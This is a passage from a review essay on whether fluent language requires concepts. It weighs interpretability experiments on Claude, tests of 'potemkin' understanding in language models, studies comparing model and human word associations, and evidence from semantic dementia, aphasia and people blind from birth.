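The fraction measures how much a small change at this layer would change the model's final state, at the current token or a later one. The researchers averaged it over a thousand passages so that it reflects what a state generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one passage. Combining *J* with the vectors the model uses to choose its output gives a direction for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives like *J*. They call the small set of word directions active at any moment, usually no more than about 25, the J-space.

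When Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8". The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but it appears in the J-space before Claude answers. To test whether Claude uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, Claude answered "6" instead of "8".

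They repeated this with 50 two-step questions. The answer that fitted the new concept became the most probable in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model computes the animal first and then its number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already includes a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

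To test recurrence, the researchers swapped the lens's direction for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude gave the right answers for China each time, so separate procedures used the same internal state. In a larger set of tests with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when it was twice as strong. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The lens has directions only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and even these may miss part of the model's state, so the failures don't show that the model lacks a shared state for a concept such as "four".

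Most of what a model encodes about a concept seems to have little effect on this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unspoken concepts in 90 two-step questions and divided each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger part outside did so in 28 per cent. When they also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the figure fell to 6 per cent. A probe that detects a concept accurately may therefore rely mostly on information that the model doesn't use for the task.

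### Comparisons with human concepts

Researchers have also looked for more abstract concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including fear, calmness and desperation. These representations reflect the text and also affect the model's behaviour. A state for FEAR can pass the tests for a concept-like state whether or not anything in the model is afraid, just as a person can understand a story about a frightened dog while feeling calm.

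However, Keeman (2026) argues in *Whether, Not Which* that studies claiming to find emotion circuits use texts with explicit emotion words, so the circuits might be detecting the word "devastated" rather than the emotion. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* uses input texts without emotion words to try to avoid this problem. But it also guides the model to express particular emotions, so it tests how a model produces emotional writing, not whether it recognises that a character who has stopped answering the phone and left her dinner untouched is grieving.

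Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, objects more generally that the features researchers extract from language models may lack the properties of human concepts. Human concepts have a structure, form hierarchies, combine systematically and stay fairly stable from one person to another. Shani cites studies in which only a fraction of the features from sparse autoencoders reappeared after retraining, mostly those with important functions, and concludes that much of the structure is specific to individual models.

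That conclusion may apply to the autoencoders rather than the language model. The studies compare autoencoders that start training from different random numbers, and these can differ even when the language model is the same. Such differences still weaken any claim that a particular feature is *the* model's concept of a dog, since another training run might have split it into one feature for pets and another for working dogs. They weaken the swap experiments much less, because a change that turns "8" into "6" has to act on something the model uses, whatever we call it.

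Shani's standard is also stricter than what an internal analogue of a concept has to meet, because an analogue only has to recur within a single model. Shani is right that this recurrence is often imperfect. The France swap failed in many variants, and Shani cites evidence that models do worse the more parts they have to combine.

### What happens to the writing

Erasing grammatical number from a model's internal states damages its grammar, but number is part of grammar, so states that represent things like places, animals and plans are more revealing. If fluent writing depended on those states at every step, changing them should produce broken sentences.

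In the experiments with Dallas and spiders, the content of the sentences changed but they remained grammatical. This is weak evidence about fluency because the model only had to supply one word after a fixed prompt, and "Sacramento" is as grammatical after "is" as "Austin" is.

Poetry is a better test. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When they suppressed these features, Claude wrote towards the rhyme "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

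The model changed the whole line to fit the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. Another line ended with "a timid hare", which suggests that the features for "rabbit" stand for something broader than the word, though a single line is weak evidence.

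These lines are grammatical, and most make sense, but they no longer rhyme. Changing the plan made the text less fluent by breaking a connection between one line and the next. This may only reflect a badly chosen word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the planned rhyme "fight" for "light", Claude changed "the coming fight" to "morning light", and the couplet still rhymed. In both studies Claude wrote a fluent line around whatever plan the experimenters gave it. Neither experiment shows how well it would write without a plan.

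Gurnee and colleagues came closer to testing necessity with eight short passages, each in a language that the text never names. In one example, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when somebody had inserted a French sentence. The lens had detected "Spanish" in all these tasks, so the same information was present throughout but affected only some of the answers.

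The lens can also miss information that a model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude text with lines of a regular length, and it continued the text with line breaks in about the right places. Claude has to keep track of the length of each line to do this, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there had no effect on the line breaks. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changed the answer to "65".

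They also removed most of the J-space at once by erasing the ten most active word directions at every token, across a range of layers, except those for words that the intact model was already likely to say next. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude still wrote fluently, and it judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and it became worse than a much smaller intact model at summarising and at writing rhyming poems. When it described an experience, its writing stayed fluent but became flatter and more mechanical.

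This is the best evidence so far that a good deal of fluent writing doesn't depend on states that a model can report and reuse for any purpose. The loss of reasoning but not grammar resembles the distinction between formal and functional competence. The poor summaries and poems suggest that fluency over longer text suffered too, because a summary has to fit a whole passage and a rhyme has to fit an earlier line.

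The model may still have relied on concept-like states to write fluently. The swap removed "Spanish" from the J-space but left the model's other information about Spanish in place, and Gurnee and colleagues say the model was still using it. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states. A state for Spanish outside the J-space could pass all four tests for a concept-like state, even though the model couldn't use it to name the language. Similarly, people can follow grammar rules that they can't state.

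A consistent story may also depend on states that are less like concepts. Millière and Buckner describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) on how language models track which property belongs to which thing. The models add the same abstract label to the vectors for a thing and its property. In a story where Anna has a spaniel and Tom has a cat, the label would connect Anna with the spaniel without containing anything about either. Without such labels, a model might mix up who has which animal even if its state for DOG was intact.

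Few experiments have tested directly whether fluent writing requires concept-like states. Most swaps count as successful if one word changes as expected, and most replace one concept with another of the same kind, so the model always has something to write about. A stronger experiment would remove every trace of the distinction between, say, dogs and cats from all the layers, then have the model write several pages about a dog and a cat. If the model mixed up the animals but every sentence was still grammatical, the distinction would be necessary for a coherent story but not for local fluency.

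Such an experiment is hard to carry out. The model might recover the distinction from the remaining text, as seemed to happen when Gurnee and colleagues changed only the part of a concept outside the J-space. If the sentences broke down instead, the cause might be general damage to the model, so the experimenters would also have to remove an equally large but unrelated part of the state and check that this did less harm.

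Even a clear result would show only that the model tested depends on its states for dogs and cats, and another system might produce fluent language without them.

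## Whether models use words as someone with the concept would

Researchers can test whether a language model has grasped a concept by asking it questions, as teachers do with pupils, even if the model's developer keeps its internal states private. But the answers are indirect evidence, because a model may answer correctly by drawing on familiar text. For example, people have discussed since 2020 how an octopus would explain a coconut catapult, so newer models may have trained on those discussions. A model may also have the concept and still answer wrongly, much as a pupil who understands addition can forget to carry a digit.

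*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) addresses this problem with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. Each concept, such as counting, has ten puzzles that use it in different ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) summarise research on ConceptARC in *PotARCin* and note that a model's score may not show that it used an unintended shortcut, or that it found a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. Several questions that use the same concept in different ways are more informative than one, because a shortcut that works for one question is unlikely to work for all of them.

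### Defining a concept and using it

If someone correctly explains that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, we expect them to recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this expectation depends on people misunderstanding concepts in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for example, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal whether a person has the concept. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions may not reveal whether a model has it.

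To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 for every piece of text that fits the concept and 0 for every piece that doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, *S*, that a person can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*.

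A model with Potemkin understanding passes tests of a concept without having the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when asked to write in it, and then seemed to recognise that its words didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example under extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

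| Model | Judging | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The published rates for judging are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled them so that 1 meant guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the failures look worse. (The post then halves the rates for writing and editing too, although nobody had doubled those, which makes the models look better than they were.)

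The post's more important objection is that the study has no human comparison. Students memorise definitions for exams and then can't apply them, so the pattern may be less unusual in people than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest. They give examples of mistakes they think a person with the concept would not make, but they selected those examples. They also tried a stricter exam that required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

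Many of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. For example, a model might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity", or construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all nine of its writing tasks in game theory but only two of the twelve on literary techniques, so arithmetic may have been part of the problem. Four of the literary techniques, including the haiku and slant rhyme, depend on how words sound. A model that learns from text gets the spelling of words without their sound, so it may fail to rhyme because of its signifiers rather than its concept of rhyme.

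Even with these reservations, the models often wrote fluent and correct definitions of concepts that they couldn't use reliably. This is some evidence that writing fluently about a concept doesn't require a good command of it, at least when the text is familiar. Definitions of haiku are common enough that a model could have learned one.

### Contradictions

A model that applies a concept wrongly may have a consistent concept that differs from ours, or it may have no consistent concept. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same models in a separate conversation whether each one fitted the concept. Guessing would produce contradictions in 50 per cent of cases. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work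 through a problem in writing before they answer, did so in 2 per cent or less.

The reasoning models did worse on a second test, in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions it had deliberately made wrong. o3-mini graded about 33 per cent incorrectly and DeepSeek-R1 25 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues call such figures a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a grader with the concept would have graded correctly. This assumes that every error comes from misunderstanding the concept, but a model can also misjudge an answer because the question was hard or because the instructions told it to reject any answer with flawed reasoning.

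Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with all 32 concepts on newer models. The closest is *PotARCin*, in which Beger and colleagues apply the same idea to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which inspired ConceptARC. They tested Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models were given five other tests: writing a program for the rule, judging five pairs of grids, inventing a pair, repairing a faulty one, and working back from an output to a possible input. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the usual way but passed all five other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent.

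Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only about a third of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2 per cent of trials with one test repeated five times. Most of the failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and only a few suggest that the model can use a rule in one way but not another.

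Beger and colleagues also checked the models' answers against the programs the models had written. When the program was correct and the answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1 per cent of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct rule, so this figure mainly shows that the wrong answers didn't come from faulty programs. Each test also began in a new conversation without the program, so the models may have inferred a different rule the second time.

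Writing out the rule was among the hardest tests for models, though they had easily given definitions in the earlier study. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule had to be written as a program that worked on hundreds of grids. Still, the result fits the suspicion that models did well in the earlier study because the definitions were familiar.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) found that open-weight models were similarly unreliable, often failing to apply a rule consistently across ten grids. Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 10.5 per cent, while the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached 63.5 per cent. A failure in one generation of models can therefore be weak evidence about the next.

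### Glarts

Researchers can also rule out familiar text by inventing a word. In a 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues asked leading models to pretend that "glart" refers to both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They argue that models capture statistical regularities in text but "do not infer grammar the way humans do".

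Futrell and Mahowald replied in April 2026 that the standard is unreasonable. They admit they picked one of the more fanciful prompts, but even as professional linguists, they weren't sure how to answer it, because it doesn't specify whether "glart" takes an object, or whether its subject pleases someone or feels pleased. Many people would do badly too. When they tried the prompt on current models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended and added that the answer might change if the verb's subject and object swapped roles. Futrell and Mahowald don't generally endorse judging models by single prompts, and one good answer is weak evidence of ability, but it does show that a language model can answer the question.

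They also point out that a model might use quite different abilities to judge a sentence and to write one. The glart question is about grammar, so it barely tests whether a model has acquired the concept GLART. A better test would be to tell a model that glarts dissolve in water and then ask for a long story about one at the seaside. If the model kept the glart out of the sea without being reminded, it would be using the new information in a way it couldn't have copied from earlier stories about glarts.

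### What comes to mind

Having a concept also affects what comes to mind, which tests with right answers don't measure. Someone who hears the word "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models on such associations, using two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In the first, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted these responses into four groups: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations. The researchers then measured whether, for example, the nouns that led people to list emotions also led the models to list them.

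The measure was the correlation *r*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375, while Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did, and resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In the second task, which used other words and categories, the best model reached 0.36 for abstract words, compared with 0.91 between groups of people.

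The human figures compare group averages, which smooth out individual differences. One person's four responses would match a group's average much less closely, so the gap between a model and an individual is smaller than the gap in these figures. In the first task, people also responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. Neither point is likely to explain the whole gap, since the models consistently gave fewer inner states.

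The gap between models and people does not seem to be specific to abstract concepts, although Chlapanis and colleagues think it is. In their second task, no model scored above about 0.53 on concrete words, while groups of people scored at least 0.92.

Larger models did no better at listing properties. In a third task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related each word to colour, emotion or time. Here their answers were much closer to people's, and larger models did better. The table shows how some of the models' ratings correlated with people's, both overall and separately for the sensory and movement scales.

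| Model | Listing properties | Rating, all scales | Rating, sensory | Rating, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 | 0.807 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.846 | 0.432 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.297 | −0.086 | 0.491 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.393 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.883 | 0.119 |
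| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.614 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best rating score, 0.760. Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so it is unclear whether the best models still fall short. Either way, models have information about how words relate to emotion and the senses, but they mostly don't use it when they list free associations.

Some of this information is visible inside the models. Using sparse autoencoders on two small Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues found features whose strength correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 on most of the scales. Some features matched those ratings more closely than the model's own answers did. Strengthening a feature related to social matters made the model list more social properties. The features weren't specific to their categories, though, and some also responded to words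 outside them.

The gap may come partly from later training. Developers train chatbots to give informative answers, and that alone may lead a chatbot asked about "justice" to mention courts before anger.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write at least as fluently as Llama 3.1 70B, but their associations were less like people's. Fluent writing therefore doesn't seem to depend on having humanlike associations.

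### Smelling flowers and moving the torso

If models learn concepts from text, their concepts should differ most from ours where the senses and the body matter most. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 words and 18 rating scales. Seven scales cover properties that don't directly concern the senses or the body, such as how exciting something is. Six are sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern actions with parts of the body, such as the torso. They compared people's ratings from two large surveys with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all now several generations old.

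One of their comparisons measured models against the agreement between one individual and another, unlike the ceilings in *The Grounding Gap*. On all seven non-bodily scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales, they found no evidence that GPT-4 matched people less well than people matched one another. The other three models fell short of that agreement on every sensory and movement scale.

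Xu and colleagues also looked at how the scales combine. "Pasta" and "roses" both get high ratings for smell, but people consider pasta more similar to noodles than to roses because of its look and taste. With the scales combined, OpenAI's models were nearly as close to people on the senses as on the non-bodily scales, but much further away on movement. Google's models were much further away on both the senses and movement.

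GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text. On scales related to vision, they were closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM were, which Hong Kong Polytechnic University describes as trained on language alone. This suggests that images help, but GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer models, so the comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

The rating task in *The Grounding Gap* gives an idea of how newer models do, although it uses different words and scales. The sensory weakness has largely disappeared in the strongest models, which reached correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Images aren't necessary for this, since Qwen3 8B, a text model, reached 0.807, while a model of the same size and family that also takes images reached 0.300. Movement is still a weakness, but that result is less certain because it comes from a single scale.

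If a model gives "lemon" a high score for taste, it has learned that people associate lemons with taste. It could learn this from text without having anything that corresponds to sourness.

### What a mismatch shows

A difference in how people and models organise concepts need not mean that the models lack them. A cook and a botanist put tomatoes in different categories, for example, but both have the concept TOMATO. People also give up detail for brevity while keeping enough to reason with. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only a big scary dog near children. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) studies whether models make this trade in the same way, using measures of how compactly information is organised in their embeddings. It presents these measures as a proxy that doesn't cover every aspect of human abstraction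 or reasoning.

We would need to see errors that don't fit together to conclude that a model has no concept at all. GPT-4o's contradictory verdicts on its own examples come closest to this, but o3-mini's verdicts are much more consistent, so not all language models contradict themselves this much. If a model had a different concept, its errors would follow a pattern, like those of the person who gives every haiku an eight-syllable line. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't check whether one mistaken rule could explain a model's errors in judging, writing and editing, so we can't tell from a high error rate alone whether the model has a different concept or none.

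A model that learned a concept from text alone should err most on things that people rarely write down. Hardly anyone describes how they use their torso to sit on a chair, and the strongest models still differ from people most on movement. The older results on the senses also fitted this explanation, but text-only models have since done well on the senses, so text must contain more about them than those results suggested.

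A model's use of one word may need a different explanation from its use of another. The model could have a concept of a chair that lacks what people learn by sitting in one, but only a memorised definition of slant rhyme. It can write fluent sentences about both, so fluency doesn't require human concepts. Fluency could still require internal states that work like concepts but differ from ours.

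## Human speakers whose language and concepts come apart

People normally learn their language and most of their concepts together, so ordinary speech can't show whether fluency depends on concepts. But brain damage sometimes harms one much more than the other. If somebody lost all their concepts and still spoke fluently, we would know that fluency doesn't require them, at least in someone who had already learned to talk.

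### Semantic dementia

In semantic dementia, parts of the brain's temporal lobes waste away, and people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. In *Semantic dementia* (1992), Hodges, Patterson and colleagues described five patients who had marked difficulty understanding single words, struggled to list animals or vehicles, and knew very little about a range of living and man-made things. Their pronunciation and grammar remained largely intact, and they could still understand grammatically complex commands.

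The patients lose knowledge of objects as well as words. Meteyard and Patterson report in *The relation between content and structure in language production* that when patients copy a drawing from memory, they may leave out a camel's hump or give a duck four legs, and that some have trouble using a corkscrew. Hearing the first sound of a missing word seldom helps them. According to Hoffman, Meteyard and Patterson (2014), in *Broadly speaking*, whether a patient can name a particular object depends on whether they can define the word and respond appropriately to the object. The paper concludes that the patients' problem is more with knowing what words mean than with finding them.

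Meteyard and Patterson compared the speech of eight patients with that of eight healthy people of similar age. Seven of the patients and all the healthy speakers gave interviews of roughly 30 to 60 minutes about memorable events in their lives, such as weddings and first jobs. The eighth patient, DV, was too impaired for the interview, so the researchers used eight minutes of his conversation before a routine test session. The table shows four of the patients' scores on standard tests, alongside average scores for healthy people.

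| | Objects named (of 64) | Words matched to pictures (of 64) | Related pictures matched (of 64) | Copying a complex figure (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DV | 1 | 2 | 20 | 35.5 |
| JC | 14 | 50 | 48 | 34 |
| MJ | 36 | 49 | 32 | 34 |
| DB | 58 | 63 | 56 | 36 |
| Healthy people | 62.3 | 64 | 56.9 | 34.2 |

DV could hold a conversation but could name only one object. He copied the figure as well as a healthy person would, so poor eyesight or general confusion can't explain why he couldn't name the others.

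The patients' speech was less normal than it sounded. They made about 24 errors per 100 utterances, compared with 7 for the healthy speakers, and their utterances were shorter (4.8 words, compared with 6.6). They used a wrong noun, verb or adjective about 14 times as often as the healthy speakers, but a wrong function word, such as a preposition, only about three times as often. (The study's main table reverses these two rates, but its text and discussion both give them in this order.) One patient said he went to school "in a box near the school", meaning a building. Another called an airport an "air station". Meteyard and Patterson found no gross violations of grammar, and agreement errors, such as "this toilets", were as rare among the patients as among the healthy speakers.

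Some of the patients' sentences didn't connect properly. One man said he "went in to / knock on the door / and meet her mum" (slashes mark pauses). In his account, he goes in before he knocks. Meteyard and Patterson counted 27 such disjointed passages among the patients and none among the healthy speakers. But the patients produced about 11,000 utterances, so this happened only about once in every 400 utterances. *Connected Speech in Neurodegenerative Language Disorders*, a 2017 review, cites other studies in which patients' speech was less coherent from one sentence to the next and contained more pronouns in place of nouns.

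### Fluency on the concepts that remain

The order in which the patients lose their knowledge suggests that they speak fluently with the concepts they have left, rather than without concepts. Patients in the milder stages are better at recognising that something is an animal than that it is a dog, and better at recognising a dog than a Labrador. Mesulam, Rogalski and colleagues (2009), in *Neurology of anomia in the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia*, found that the biggest single cause of naming problems was blurred distinctions between members of the same category.

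The patients' vocabulary also shrinks toward more general words. Where a healthy speaker would say "cathedral", Hoffman and colleagues expect a patient to say "church", "building" or "place", depending on how severe the condition is. They tested this on the interviews with seven of the patients, using a large body of text to measure how varied each word's contexts are. "Spinach" scores 0.99 because it nearly always occurs in passages about food. "Predicament" scores 1.93, and function words such as "which" reach about 2.4.

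Hoffman and colleagues then took the healthy speakers' words and replaced every one that scored below 1.45 with a general noun such as "thing", "place" or "person". The result had almost the same mix of common and rare, concrete and abstract words as the patients' speech. Replacing rare words instead gave a worse match. The researchers chose the cut-off that best fitted the patients on half of the words, then checked it on the other half. The match concerns only the mix of words, so it doesn't show that the altered interviews would make sense, but it suggests that the patients' vocabulary is roughly what a healthy speaker would have left after losing the most specific words.

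The patients' grammar also becomes narrower. In a later study of the same eight patients, *Ever decreasing circles*, Meteyard, Quain and Patterson again found no gross errors, but the patients used fewer constructions with several auxiliary verbs and endings (such as "might have been stolen"). The paper also describes earlier research in which patients said water was "coming down" when healthy speakers said it was "overflowing", and a Spanish patient had trouble producing passive sentences on request.

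Some patients kept more of their grammar than this. Kavé, Leonard and colleagues, in *Structurally well-formed narrative production in the face of severe conceptual deterioration*, followed a woman with semantic dementia for three years. She retold the story of Cinderella three times in that period, and Meteyard and colleagues report that her number of well-formed sentences didn't differ from that of healthy speakers. But the last two times, she needed pictures of the story to say enough to analyse, so some of the content came from the pictures because she could no longer supply it herself.

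Patients' pronunciation is further evidence that they mostly use words they still understand. When they repeat lists of words they no longer understand, they often mix up the sounds, saying "rint, mug" for "mint, rug". They hardly ever do this in conversation. Meteyard and Patterson suggest that in conversation patients say only words whose meanings are still fairly stable, or words that belong to stock phrases. Patients could be producing the stock phrases fluently without the concepts, but such phrases would not be enough for an hour's interview about their own lives.

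DV is the patient who comes closest to fluency without concepts. In eight minutes of conversation, he said things like "we were allowed to go in" and "they stop for a drink there". Tests show that he had lost most of his knowledge of particular objects, but they don't cover the concepts behind "allowed", "go" and "drink". He would be a counterexample only if he had lost those too, and a short chat about everyday activities can't settle whether he had. Conversation is also an easy test, because about 70 per cent of normal utterances are simple clauses with one participant, and patients can avoid subjects they know little about.

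Semantic dementia is a rough human equivalent of the missing experiment, which would erase a language model's distinction between dogs and cats. Patients have lost many such distinctions, but their sentences are still mostly grammatical. They usually become vague instead of mixing the animals up. A story about things that went to places can still be fluent, since it can be grammatical and relevant, but the listener learns little from it. Detailed concepts therefore seem necessary for saying anything specific, though not for grammar.

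These results also challenge Barenholtz's proposal that people may produce words by predicting them from earlier words. If that were the whole explanation, a patient who had forgotten what a cathedral is should still be able to say "cathedral" after "Canterbury". Instead, patients tend to lose the word and the knowledge together. A single loss is the simpler explanation, but two separate losses could explain some of the match between what patients can name and what they know. The disease could damage separate stores of words and knowledge at once, with familiar words and familiar objects surviving longest.

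Meteyard and Patterson suggest that grammar survives because it is so general. A rule about nouns applies to every noun, so a speaker who has lost "stethoscope" still has thousands of other reminders of the rule. They also compare producing sentences to a skill people use without thinking. But the patients, who were 65 on average, had learned this skill as children with healthy concepts and had practised it for decades. Their cases are evidence about what a person needs to stay fluent, but little evidence about what anyone needs to become fluent. A language model has to become fluent from nothing, with a different design and far more text than any person encounters, so it might learn to do so without concepts even if people never could.

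### Wernicke's aphasia

Wernicke's aphasia at first seems a better example of language without concepts. People with this condition, which usually follows a stroke, speak at a normal pace and with normal intonation, but they use so many wrong or invented words that listeners often can't work out what they mean. They also have trouble understanding others.

Clinicians call the speech of people with Wernicke's aphasia fluent because it flows easily, but it is often too disconnected to count as fluent in the sense that matters for language models. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (2015) gives people with chronic Wernicke's aphasia as an example of patients who cannot generate meaningful language. Their speech is more like Shannon's early samples of random English, which sounded right for a few words at a time, than like the output of a modern chatbot.

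It is also unclear whether patients with Wernicke's aphasia lack concepts. Someone may know what a fork is for but be unable to produce the word, or say another word without noticing. The condition is therefore not clear evidence of fluency without concepts, since both the fluency and the loss of concepts are uncertain.

### Thought without language

In global aphasia, which is close to the reverse of semantic dementia, extensive brain damage leaves people with very little language. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) examined two people with the condition, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had damaged much of the left side of the brain, including its language regions. Both had severe problems with grammar, and neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 of 60 pictures and P.R. named 2. The study nevertheless concluded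 that people don't need the brain's language network to understand events presented without words.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue for a double dissociation between language and thought, which means that damage can impair either one while largely sparing the other. People who think without language show that thought doesn't require language, but not that language can do without thought. To show that fluency doesn't require concepts, researchers would need to find people who remain fluent after losing their concepts. Patients with semantic dementia keep too many concepts to be a clear example.

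Researchers also disagree about how well people reason without language. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* (2021) reviews studies by Baldo and coworkers. In one, stroke patients with worse language also did worse at sorting cards by rules that changed and at solving visual puzzles. In another, people with aphasia had more trouble with puzzles that required them to work out relations than with puzzles they could solve by matching a pattern. These results do not prove that the language impairment caused the poor performance, because a large stroke may also damage neighbouring brain regions needed for reasoning.

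The 2015 paper on impaired reasoning raises a better objection. Many of the patients who reason well have lost their grammar but still understand single words, so they may still be able to talk to themselves silently. S.A. and P.R., for example, both did well at matching words with pictures. The paper proposes people with chronic Wernicke's aphasia as a better test, although they are rarer.

In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull rejects the view of Fedorenko and colleagues altogether and holds that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. He argues from the philosophy of art and linguistic theory, so his case doesn't explain how people with so little language left can understand events. Even if language creates thoughts, it doesn't follow that speakers need concepts beforehand to produce fluent sentences.

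### What blind people know about appearance

People who have been blind from birth are better evidence about how speakers acquire concepts, because they learn to talk about colours and shapes they have never seen. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* contrasts their case with Aristotle's belief that nobody can think without mental images. Blind people seem to talk just like sighted people, with no sign of missing concepts. In several studies, their knowledge strongly resembled that of sighted people, even for things that people usually learn about by looking.

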